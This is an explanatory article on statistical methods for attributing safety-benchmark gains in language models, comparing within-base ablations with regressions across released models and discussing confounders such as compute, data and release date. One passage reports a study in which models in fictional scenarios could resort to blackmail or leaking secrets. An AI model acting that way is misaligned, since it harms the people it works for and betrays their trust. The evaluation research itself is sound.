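# Attributing safety gains in language models: controlled ablations on one base model versus regression across released models

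## What does it mean to say that a method made a model safer?

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers test them for safety, for instance by asking a model for help with a crime many times and counting how often it declines. When a new model does better than the last one, the developer often credits a particular training method. Attributing the gain means working out how much of it that method caused. Researchers do this in two main ways. In a *within-base ablation*, they train versions of one model that differ only in the method. In a *cross-model regression*, they look for a statistical relation between methods and safety scores across many models that various developers have already released.

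In a hypothetical case, a developer releases model A and, a year later, model B. Out of 100 harmful requests, A refuses 70 and B refuses 82. B's training included a new safety method and A's didn't, so the developer announces that the method made the model safer.

The safety method may have made B safer. But the developer also used twice as much computation on B, and a more capable model may detect a disguised request that A missed. B was trained on different text, which perhaps contained fewer instructions for building weapons. The developer also changed several other steps in the later part of training along with the safety method. Some of the 12 points may be luck, because training and testing both involve random choices. Any of these could account for part or all of the gap, and we can't tell from the two scores alone how much each contributed.

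### From raw text to a released model

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, its *parameters*, to predict what comes next in a piece of text. Training adjusts these numbers in stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the stages for readers outside the field.

*Pretraining* comes first. The developer collects and cleans an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, and has the model predict it piece by piece, adjusting the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting *base model* has absorbed a great deal of information, but it continues text rather than acting as an assistant, and it has not yet been trained when to refuse.

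All later training is *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers, one of which a person or another model preferred. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and a scoring procedure rewards good ones and penalises bad ones. Bengio and colleagues note that developers typically alternate between these techniques and tests until the results meet their specification. A finished model's safety score therefore depends partly on when its developer stopped.

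Developers can apply a safety method at any point along this path. They can remove dangerous documents before pretraining, add example refusals to the fine-tuning data, or leave the model unchanged and put a separate filter around it that blocks harmful requests. If they add a filter, a test of the finished chatbot measures the filter as well as the model.

The *training recipe* consists of the architecture (the layout of the network), the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the post-training steps, and the random *seed*, a number that determines such things as the initial parameter values and the order of the data. A *safety intervention* is a change to the recipe whose effect on safety someone wants to know. In the invented case, the developer made the intervention and changed much of the rest of the recipe at the same time.

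### Training compute

Of the other things that changed between A and B, the extra computation is the easiest to put a number on. *Training compute* is the amount of computation that goes into training a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication, say, of two numbers. For many language models a rough formula will do:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters. D is the number of *tokens*, or word fragments, that the model trains on, counting a token again each time it is used. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the six comes from adding two steps. Each parameter takes about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training software works backwards from the error to calculate how each parameter should change.

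The European Commission (2025) estimates the training compute of several example models in its guidelines for companies covered by the EU's AI Act. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A much smaller model, with 600 million parameters, took more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it was trained on 36 trillion tokens. If models A and B both have 8 billion parameters, and the developer trained A on 5 trillion tokens and B on 10 trillion, then A took 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP and B took 4.8 × 10²³.

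These figures are approximate. The formula suits large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token, and the European Commission accepts any estimate within 30 percent. It also lets companies leave out the compute used to train a *reward model*, an auxiliary model that scores answers during reinforcement learning. A safety method that relies heavily on a reward model can therefore appear to need no extra compute. When researchers report *matched compute*, meaning that the versions with and without the method got the same amount of training computation, it's worth checking what they counted.

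Equal compute doesn't guarantee equal ability either. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened, partly because developers now get gains from data generated by other models and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

### What a safety score is

A safety *benchmark* is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. HarmBench, for example, has 400 items. Some are direct harmful requests, some embed the request in a longer scenario, and some ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. On HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford, two other language models grade each answer on a five-point scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) audited that leaderboard and counted an answer as a pass only when both graders gave it full marks.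 By that standard, the 81 models on the leaderboard passed 67 percent of the HarmBench items on average.

Almost every model passed almost every item on three other datasets of harmful requests from the same leaderboard, where the average pass rate was between 92 and 94 percent. A better safety method could therefore raise these scores only slightly.

A model can also refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next, because it picks its words partly at random. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) therefore gave each request its own probability of refusal when it tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful requests. B's 82 is likewise the result of one partly random run, and a second run of the same test might give 80 or 85.

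### The treatment effect

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, treat questions about training methods the way statisticians treat questions about medicines. Write ψ for a training recipe, a for a change to it (the "treatment"), and y for the outcome, here the safety score. Then y(a) is the score with the change and y(∅) is the score without it. The *treatment effect* is

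τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The E stands for expected value, the average over many repetitions. In words, the treatment effect is the expected safety score with the intervention minus the expected score without it, with everything else in the recipe fixed. (König and colleagues count the seed as part of the recipe, so strictly the average covers only the randomness that remains once the seed is fixed. In practice it makes sense to average over several seeds as well, since an effect that appears with one seed and vanishes with the next is of little use to anyone.)

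The ψ in the formula means that a method's effect depends on the recipe it is applied to. The same method may have a larger effect on another recipe, or none.

For model B, the treatment effect is the difference between B's expected score and what B would have scored if the developer had trained it in exactly the same way but without the safety method. Nobody has that number. A's score of 70 is no substitute for it, because A came from a different recipe. Leaving luck aside, the gap between the two models splits into two parts:

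B − A = (B − B without the method) + (B without the method − A)

The first bracket is the effect of the method, the second is the effect of everything else that changed, and we can observe only their sum.

| B's score without the method (unobserved) | Effect of the method | Effect of everything else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 66 | +16 | −4 |
| 70 | +12 | 0 |
| 79 | +3 | +9 |
| 82 | 0 | +12 |

Every row fits the published scores equally well. In the top row, the other changes made B less safe and the method more than made up for it, so the developer understates the method's effect. In the bottom row, the method had no effect.

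In medicine the missing outcome can never be observed, because a patient either took the pill or didn't. A model's developer could, in principle, run the recipe again without the method. The *ideal experiment*, as König and colleagues call it, is to train many models with the treatment and many without, and compare the averages. They consider it infeasible for the largest models, which developers can afford to train only once. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

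How hard it is to produce a version of B without its safety method depends on the stage of training that uses the method. If the method is part of post-training, the developer only has to repeat post-training from the same base model. If the method filters the pretraining data, the developer has to repeat pretraining. In both cases, only one version is released, so the other version's score has to come from an experiment or an estimate.

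### Two ways to estimate the missing score

A within-base ablation produces the missing version. A researcher post-trains two copies of the same base model, one with the intervention and one without it, keeping the compute and the rest of the recipe the same. The copy without the intervention is the *control arm*, and deciding what it should receive instead is hard. The researcher repeats this with several seeds and compares the averages. In the invented case, the developer would redo the post-training of B's base model without the safety method. If the resulting models refused 79 requests on average and models trained with B's recipe averaged 82, the method added 3 refusals. An outsider without access to B's base model can run the same experiment on a smaller, openly available one, but the result then applies to the smaller model.

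In a cross-model regression, each released model is one observation. The researcher records public information about each model, including its safety score, whether its recipe included the method, its size, its release date, and perhaps a *capability score* that condenses its results on general ability tests into one number. The researcher then fits an equation that predicts the safety score from the other variables, and takes the method's coefficient as an estimate of its effect. *Safetywashing* (2024) used released chat models in a related way to see how closely safety benchmarks track capability. The approach is attractive because the evidence comes from full-sized models that someone else has already paid to train. However, developers chose the method along with the rest of each model's recipe, rather than assigning it at random.

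### Four kinds of validity

To compare designs like these, König and colleagues adopt four types of validity from the social sciences. Each type concerns a different step between the number a study calculates and the claim people want to make with it.

*Statistical validity* is how close the number is to what unlimited data would give. Here, it concerns whether B would still beat A with new requests and new seeds. If each model had answered its own random draw of 100 requests, the standard error of the 12-point gap would be about 6 points, so the gap is about twice what chance in the choice of requests would typically produce. That calculation leaves out chance in training. With only one A and one B, extra test questions can't show how much a second B, trained with another seed, would differ from the first. An ablation can address this by training more versions. A regression is limited to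 existing models, and only a few of them have fully documented recipes.

*Internal validity* concerns whether the method is the reason that models with it reliably score higher. If mostly newer models use the method, and newer models also train on cleaner data, the method will appear to improve safety even if it does nothing. The release date is a *confounder*, something that influences both whether a model received the method and how safe the model is. *Selection bias*, which comes from the choice of which models get published or enter the sample, can also create a false association. König and colleagues regard internal validity as the main weakness of studies that rely on released models, because the data can't show whether such a study has dealt with every confounder. A well-run ablation mostly avoids this problem because the two versions of the model differ only in the method.

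Ablations tend to have weak *external validity*, meaning that an effect that is real for one recipe may not hold for the recipe that matters. A method that adds 10 points to a small open model may add nothing to B, and more experiments on small models can't settle this without a test at the larger scale. A regression includes large models, but it averages over many recipes. If the method's effect varies from one recipe to another (*effect heterogeneity*), the average may be wrong for B.

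*Construct validity* is about whether the treatment and the score stand for what people take them to stand for. B refuses more of the test requests, for example, but it may not be safer. König and colleagues mostly set aside whether a benchmark measures what it claims to, since that question comes up even in an ideal experiment. It therefore affects both ablations and regressions. There is good reason to worry about it with safety benchmarks, since *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found significant shortcomings.

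On HarmBench, Stewart and colleagues found that three numbers per model, one each for direct requests, requests inside a scenario and copyright items, predicted held-back answers clearly better than one number did. If a single tendency to refuse harmful requests drove the scores, one number should predict fairly well which items a model passes. The copyright items stood out most. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with judging a request harmful and declining it. These items make up a quarter of the benchmark, so a developer who removed duplicate song lyrics from the training data could raise a model's score without changing its willingness to help with a crime. Even without the copyright items, separate numbers for direct requests and requests inside a scenario predicted slightly better than one.

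A method may appear to make a model safer on one refusal benchmark but not on another. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked them. Benchmarks that supposedly measure refusal often ranked the models in largely unrelated ways. "Refusal" may cover several different behaviours, so the tests aren't necessarily bad, but a 12-point gain on one is weak evidence of a gain on another.

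They also found that models with higher refusal scores tended to do worse on tests of *over-refusal*, which contain harmless requests that a model should answer. If B now also refuses questions about how to kill a frozen computer process, some of its 12 extra refusals may come from a general reluctance to answer rather than better judgement. We can't distinguish the two with a benchmark made up only of harmful requests.

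## What does a regression across released models estimate?

An outsider who doubts the claim about model B can't retrain it without the safety method, but can use regression to compare released models that have the method with others that don't. The resulting estimate equals the treatment effect only under a demanding condition. A simpler study, which ignores whether models used the method and measures how closely safety follows capability, is a good place to start.

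### Correlating safety with capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues studied 26 chat models released by mid-2024, ranging from half a billion to 180 billion parameters. They put the models' scores on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics problems and medical exam questions, in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1 so that a benchmark with widely spread scores wouldn't dominate.

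They then calculated the table's *first principal component*. This is a set of weights, one for each benchmark, chosen so that the weighted sum of the columns varies as much as possible from model to model. (The squares of the weights have to add up to 1, or larger weights would always win.) A model's capability score is its own weighted sum:

K = w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + w₁₂B₁₂

Each B is the model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. If all the weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, at 4.85, and the smallest Qwen model scored −7.56. This score accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the chat models' capability results.

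For the last step, they scored the same models on safety benchmarks, reversed any scale on which a higher score meant a less safe model, and calculated the *Spearman correlation* between safety and capability, which compares how the two scores rank the models. It is 100 percent if the rankings are identical, −100 percent if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. (Most other studies write these values as 1, −1 and 0.) They also calculated the correlation between safety and training compute for 21 of the models.

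| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that graders prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| ANLI | Correct logical inferences on examples that fooled earlier models | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to get around refusals | −31.4% | −15.2% |
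| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Not knowing facts useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with 67.5 percent, the average correlation between two capability benchmarks. That comparison slightly favors their case, because a score built from twelve tests is less noisy than any one test and so tends to correlate better with other benchmarks. It is fairer to compare the figures with the correlations between each of the twelve tests and the combined score, which ranged from 61.5 to 89.7 percent. MT-Bench, a supposed test of alignment with human preferences, falls well inside that range. A developer could therefore expect a higher MT-Bench score just from training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety, and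 by their count around half of the safety benchmarks allow it.

The negative figures have different explanations. A model with more knowledge of biology also has more knowledge of dangerous biology, so a strong negative correlation on the biosecurity test is expected. The more capable models of 2024 were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak.

The *Brier score* can isolate calibration within one model but mostly measure accuracy across many. A model has good *calibration* if, for example, the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right 70 percent of the time. The Brier score is the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the correct answers, and it equals a calibration error plus a term that shrinks as the model gets more accurate. When researchers try several calibration methods on one model, accuracy may hardly change, so they can use the Brier score to see which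 method works. Across the released chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, however, the Brier score had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 percent for a measure of calibration error alone. They doubt that a norm of holding the model fixed would last, and recommend the calibration error in both settings.

### Larger and newer samples

All 26 of those chat models had open weights. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 chat models, including closed models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok families, on eight safety benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body where two of the four authors work, published the study in August.

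*Item response theory* comes from the design of exams for people. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together:

P(model passes item) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5, so a model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has an even chance of passing. "Ability" here means only a tendency to give answers that score well on the benchmark.

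The researchers estimated each model's ability on each of eight benchmarks, then looked for a smaller number of factors that could explain the eight abilities. Among the 134 models with complete data, one factor explained 47 percent of the variation and three explained 77 percent. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. They are confident that there are at least two factors, but less sure about the third. Strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. HarmBench and a similar test, SORRY-Bench, ranked the models in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.89, but both had a correlation of around −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard, a test of over-refusal.

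Researchers must therefore choose which kind of safety a regression will explain. If a method makes models refuse more of everything, its estimated effect would be positive with HarmBench as the outcome and negative with OR-Bench-Hard, and averaging the two benchmarks could hide both effects. Capability is easier to condense into one number. In Desai and colleagues' comparison, benchmarks for any one capability ranked the models consistently, while refusal benchmarks often did not.

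*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters, on five safety datasets to find features that make models safe. It scored each model by taking its worst result on each dataset across several attack conditions and averaging the five.

Model size had no consistent relation to safety. Larger Gemma models were safer, but in the GPT-OSS, Qwen, Llama and distilled DeepSeek families the larger models tended to be less safe. Some of these trends are based on few models. GPT-OSS, for example, has only two sizes.

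The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. All three reason step by step before answering, and Li and colleagues take the ranking as support for the view that such reasoning makes models safer. But all three also use a *mixture-of-experts* architecture, in which only part of the network is active for each token, and OpenAI developed two of them. Li and colleagues decline to credit the architecture because the developers' safety data, training methods and safety efforts are "not directly comparable", but that reservation applies equally to reasoning.

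The same data allow a closer comparison, because two of the Qwen base models have both a version post-trained to reason and a version post-trained to answer directly. The reasoning versions were less safe when no attack was added, and safer only against the strongest attacks. A reader of the overall ranking would have expected reasoning to help throughout.

### The regression equation

Neither the 26-model study nor the 192-model study recorded which models had received a particular safety method, so neither can credit a gain to one. A researcher who wants to do that needs an equation such as

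safety = a + b × intervention + c × capability + error

Each released model supplies one row of data. The intervention variable is 1 if the model's recipe included the method and 0 if it didn't. a is the predicted safety score of a model with a capability score of 0 and no intervention, and c is the number of safety points associated with one more point of capability. The error stands for everything else that makes one model safer than another. *Ordinary least squares*, the standard way to fit such an equation, finds the a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared errors.

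The coefficient that matters for attribution is b, which equals the gap in average safety between models with the method and models without it, minus c times the gap in average capability. Suppose that models with the method average 84 on the safety test and models without it average 72, but that the models with the method are also 2 points more capable on average. If the fitted value of c is 3, capability accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 of the 12 points, and b is the other 6.

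We can call those 6 points the effect of the method only if we assume that the error term is unrelated to which models use it. This means that, apart from the method and capability, nothing that affects safety is more common among models with the method than among those without it. Assigning the method at random would make this true on average, but developers don't do that.

### Omitted-variable bias

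It's possible to calculate what happens when the assumption fails. Suppose that careful filtering of the training data also improves safety. The complete equation is then

safety = a + b × intervention + c × capability + d × filtering + error

where filtering is 1 for models with carefully filtered data and 0 for the rest, and d is the number of points that filtering adds. If the developers keep their data practices secret, the researcher has to leave this variable out.

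Filtering may still be related to the variables the researcher does have. A second regression describes how:

filtering = p + δ × intervention + q × capability + remainder

The coefficient δ measures how much more common filtering is among adopters of the method than among non-adopters of the same capability. Least squares guarantees that the remainder has no correlation with the intervention or with capability. Putting the second equation into the first gives

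safety = (a + dp) + (b + dδ) × intervention + (c + dq) × capability + (d × remainder + error)

This has the same form as the equation without filtering, and its new error term, in the last bracket, is unrelated to the two variables that remain. It is therefore the equation that the researcher's regression will find. The coefficient on the intervention is now b + dδ instead of b, and the difference is the *omitted-variable bias*:

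bias = d × δ

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives the same product of two factors, the missing variable's effect on the outcome and its imbalance between the two groups after adjusting for the variables in the equation. If either factor is zero, leaving the variable out does not bias the estimate.

Suppose a model with neither the method nor careful filtering scores 70, the method adds 5 points, and careful filtering adds 10. All the models are equally capable. Of the developers who adopt the method, 80 percent also filter carefully, compared with 20 percent of the others.

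| | Share that filter | Score with filtering | Score without filtering | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models with the method | 80% | 85 | 75 | 83 |
| Models without the method | 20% | 80 | 70 | 72 |

The averages differ by 11 points, as the formula predicts: 5 + 10 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 11. Filtering accounts for 6 of those points. If the researcher knew which models were filtered, they could compare filtered models with filtered models (85 against 80) and unfiltered with unfiltered (75 against 70), and would find the correct 5 points both times.

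Adding more models doesn't remove the bias. If the sample grew from twenty models to two thousand and the shares stayed the same, the estimate would just vary less around 11. The bias can also be negative. If 20 percent of adopters and 80 percent of non-adopters filtered, the regression would give 5 − 6 = −1, and a useful method would look slightly harmful.

Researchers often have some idea of the direction of each factor even if they can't measure it. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) describes how they commonly "sign the bias" by reasoning about how the missing variable relates to the treatment and to the outcome. Formal *sensitivity analysis* calculates how strong a missing variable would have to be to overturn the result. In the example, with the imbalance at 0.6, the missing variable would have to be worth about 18 points to account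 for the whole coefficient of 11. A researcher who found that implausible could conclude that the method has some effect, but not that it adds 11 points.

The clustered assignment in that paper's title is a likely complication with language models, because a developer who adopts a safety method may well apply it to an entire family of models. The 192 models in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues come from about three dozen developers, and 36 of the models are from Alibaba. If all 36 got the same safety training, they are closer to one observation of that training than to 36, and a standard error that treats them as independent will be too small.

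Benchmarks measure capability imperfectly, so adjusting for a benchmark score removes only part of the influence of true capability, and b includes some of the rest. The method may also change capability. Suppose it directly adds 5 safety points but lowers capability by one point, and each point of capability is worth 2 safety points. Adopting the method then raises safety by only 3 points in total, but a regression that holds capability fixed gives 5. Which figure is right depends on the question. Someone deciding whether to use the method on a given base model would want the total effect of 3 points.

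### The dispute over the 2024 correlations

In an online discussion of *Safetywashing*, a reader pointed out that more capable models tend to be newer and that their developers have probably put more safety work into them. This is in effect an omitted-variable objection, because a positive correlation between capability and safety might then reflect the history of the field more than the benchmark. The reader added that developers might start removing dangerous knowledge from their most capable models, which would turn the correlation for weapons knowledge from negative to positive with no change to the test. Someone could also lower a benchmark's correlation by choosing a sample with many heavily safety-trained models.

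One of the paper's authors agreed that the correlations don't establish a causal or intrinsic link. They depend on the choice of capability benchmarks and of models, the author wrote, and the paper doesn't claim that they will persist in more capable models or in models with new safety techniques. The author defended them as a practical first step towards finding out which safety problems will remain as models get larger. An earlier draft had given more space to the idea of a *model class*, meaning models produced with the same mix of techniques, and the author thought that the method makes most sense within one class or even one model family. (The reader had also asked why the study used a principal component instead of a plain average. It gives more weight to benchmarks that separate the models well, the author replied, but an average would probably lead to similar conclusions.)

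The choice of models can greatly affect the measured relationship between safety and capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models in fictional scenarios where they could resort to blackmail or leak secrets, and counted how often they avoided it. The correlation between this score and capability was −0.45 among 21 models from 2024 and 2025, +0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 for all 40 together. Chance could explain the change, but someone with only the original 21 models might have concluded that capability makes models less safe.

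Smaller samples give less reliable estimates. Wang and colleagues saw what looked like a trade-off between two safety benchmarks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

The choice of capability measure also matters, and researchers don't always agree on what counts as one. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) uses a multilingual knowledge test. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses ratings from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between those ratings and safety. Ren and colleagues had instead treated LMArena ratings as a safety benchmark, under the heading of alignment, and found a 62.1 percent correlation with capability.

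An apparent relation between capability and safety can disappear after controlling for differences between models, languages or developers. *XL-SafetyBench* tested ten models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations, higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks, with a correlation of −0.47. Subtracting each model's average and each language's average shrank the correlation to −0.03. This adjusted correlation measures whether a model is unusually safe in the languages where it is unusually knowledgeable. Wang and colleagues likewise found that, among models from the same developer, the relation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others, with an average close to zero.

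Restricting the regression to one class of models shows more clearly whether safety rises with capability under a given training recipe, but it can make attribution impossible. If every model in the class received the same safety training, the intervention variable has the same value in every row, and the regression can't estimate its coefficient, b. To learn whether a method works, the researcher needs models with and without it, and among released models those usually differ in other ways as well.

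### What the comparison does well

Cross-model studies can include models that no outsider could retrain. Anyone with paid access can put the same test questions to closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and compare them with open models, without the developer cooperating or revealing the training recipe. But a company can change the system behind a model's name. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues asked one hosted model the same questions two months apart, and its results differed on 33.6 percent of the TruthfulQA items, when repeat runs would normally differ on about 2 percent. A study of closed models should therefore record the date of every test.

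The design is also useful for description. The correlations in *Safetywashing* show that, among the chat models of 2024, avoiding misconceptions improved with scale, resistance to jailbreaks didn't, and sycophancy got worse. A funder choosing between problems can use these correlations without knowing what caused them. If a problem has persisted through several rounds of larger models, waiting for the next round is a poor plan. The correlations need updating as training methods change, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

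A cross-model study can also provide evidence that a safety gain isn't just a capability gain. Among the more capable models that Wang and colleagues tested, the share of decisions in which a model avoided blackmail and leaking ranged from 1 to 100 percent. After they adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in the models' ranks on that test, and for more than half on a jailbreak test. "None of this is causal," they write, and their two knowledge tests may have missed other abilities that matter. Still, the results suggest that developers are doing something that affects safety apart from making models more knowledgeable. But developers make many choices about data, post-training and timing, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

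## How do training data, post-training and release date distort the comparison?

Models that use a particular safety method usually differ from other models in several other ways that can bias a regression. Some of these differences raise the method's estimated effect and others lower it, and public information is enough to correct for only a few.

### Release date

Newer models are more likely to have been trained with any given recent method. They also tend to be larger, and their developers have had more practice at passing safety tests. Leaving release dates out of the regression therefore biases the method's estimated effect upward if these other differences raise safety scores, and downward if they lower them, as larger size did on the sycophancy test in *Safetywashing*.

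Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, put 72 models in charge of a simulated hospital robot and gave each one 270 harmful instructions, such as ignoring an emergency alarm. The models' responses broke medical ethics rules 54.4 percent of the time on average. Among the open-weight models, size and release date were the main predictors of safety in a regression that also included model family. But the release-date coefficient combines the effects of everything relevant that developers changed between January 2024 and April 2026, apart from size.

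Release dates are public, so a researcher can add them to the equation. The cost is precision. Adding variables multiplies the variance of the method's coefficient by

1 / (1 − R²)

where R² is the share of the variation in the method variable that the other variables explain. If date and capability together predict 90 percent of the variation in who uses the method, the variance is ten times what it would be if they predicted none, and the standard error is about three times as large. An effect of 5 points can easily disappear in that.

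Release date and capability are also correlated. In a sample of 96 models, *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main capability factor. Adjusting every benchmark for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation from 74.5 to 59.6 percent, though the uncertainty range included no drop. A regression that adjusts for capability therefore also partly adjusts for date, and it's hard to say how much.

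A linear term for release date only controls for steady trends. If many developers started cleaning their data in the same few months that they adopted the method, the regression would attribute the sudden improvement from cleaner data to the method.

### Undisclosed pretraining data

Companies routinely keep even the parameter counts of closed models secret, and König and colleagues point out that the pretraining data mix is commonly missing for open-weight models too. Full disclosure wouldn't solve the problem by itself, because a data mix can have thousands of components, far more than the number of documented training runs, and a regression that included every component would have no unique solution. Some researchers use a proxy, such as how well the model predicts text from each domain, but this measures what the model learned, which isn't quite the same as the data it was trained on.

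A small amount of pretraining data can affect measured safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining, using either web text or safety-related text, and then applied the same post-training. On AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, the measured erosion of safety was 11.8 after the web text and 7.2 after the safety text. The safety text consisted of 219 million tokens repeated to reach 500 million. A single pass gave 7.9, so repetition explains little of the benefit.

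Model A from the opening example was pretrained on 5 trillion tokens, so 500 million would be 0.01 percent of its pretraining data and might have much less effect. But an outsider comparing two such models would see the same architecture and post-training, and could not tell why one was safer.

The regression overestimates a method's effect on safety if the developers who adopt it also take more care over their training data. It could underestimate the effect if some developers adopt the method because their data left them with an unsafe base model. Outsiders can't adjust for these differences in data, except for the few models whose training data is fully public, so they have to rely on sensitivity analysis.

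### Post-training steps that come together

Suppose that developers always introduced a new form of preference optimization and a new set of example refusals together. The two variables then have the same value for every model, and the regression can estimate only their combined effect. Adding more models with the same pairing doesn't help. If 3 models out of 50 have one change without the other, the regression can produce separate estimates, but how it divides the combined effect depends entirely on those 3 models and whatever else is unusual about them.

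In Nakao and Takemoto's study, the median violation rate was 23.7 percent for proprietary models and 72.8 percent for open-weight ones. The proprietary models may be larger or have more safety training, and some may have an external filter. Any of these differences could explain the 49-point gap, and the companies don't publish enough to separate their effects.

Other parts of the bundle can make a model less safe. The title of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) gives its main finding, and Nakao and Takemoto cite earlier evidence that this can happen even when the fine-tuning data are harmless. If the developers who use a safety method also do more fine-tuning for coding or mathematics, the method will look weaker than it is. (Fine-tuning for a field doesn't reliably help with safety in that field either. Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with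 their general-purpose counterparts and found no significant overall benefit.)

Technical reports often name the post-training steps, so a researcher can record each one as present or absent. This is better than leaving post-training out of the regression, but it treats training on a thousand example refusals and training on a million as the same intervention.

### Training that resembles the test

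A developer can prepare a model for a type of test without using any of the test's questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task* and consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test's own questions and answers. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, or try several data mixes and keep the one with the best benchmark results. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an automated version, in which a classifier ranks documents by their resemblance to benchmark examples and the researchers keep the top 10 percent of the text.

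To find out how much this matters, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, including the Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested them on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and on GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, because technical reports from around then began to mention practices such as putting instructions and answers into pretraining data. Then they fitted

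accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × new + error

Here, r is the score from random guessing and C is pretraining compute. The models do no better than guessing until log C reaches c, and α is the gain per unit of log C after that. The variable "new" is 1 for models trained after November 2023, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. θ was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

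Next, they trained all the models on the same material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model went through the material three times before being tested again. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer ones had already been trained on similar material.

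They also produced the effect deliberately by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the practice material. At equal compute, the copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When both groups were then trained on the full practice material, the gap fell to 0.6 points on each benchmark.

Leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation, because memorised answers should help whether or not the options are lettered. Practice at multiple choice helps only when they are. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the researchers listed the answers as options A to D. They had no clear lead when the researchers instead scored each answer by the probability the model gave it as a continuation of the question. On MMLU, the lead also disappeared without the lettered options.

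The check most relevant to attribution compared models by training language instead of release date. At equal compute, models trained on both English and Chinese text beat those trained mainly on English by 9 points on MMLU and 12 on GSM8K. After all the models had the same practice, the gap was about one point. A researcher who had earlier run the regression with "includes Chinese text" as the intervention would have found a large benefit from a choice that probably made little difference.

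The correction worked less well on some of the five newer benchmarks that the study also covered:

| Benchmark | Gap before shared practice (points) | Gap after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| GPQA | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| MuSR | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| BBH | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| MMLU Pro | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| MATH Level 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

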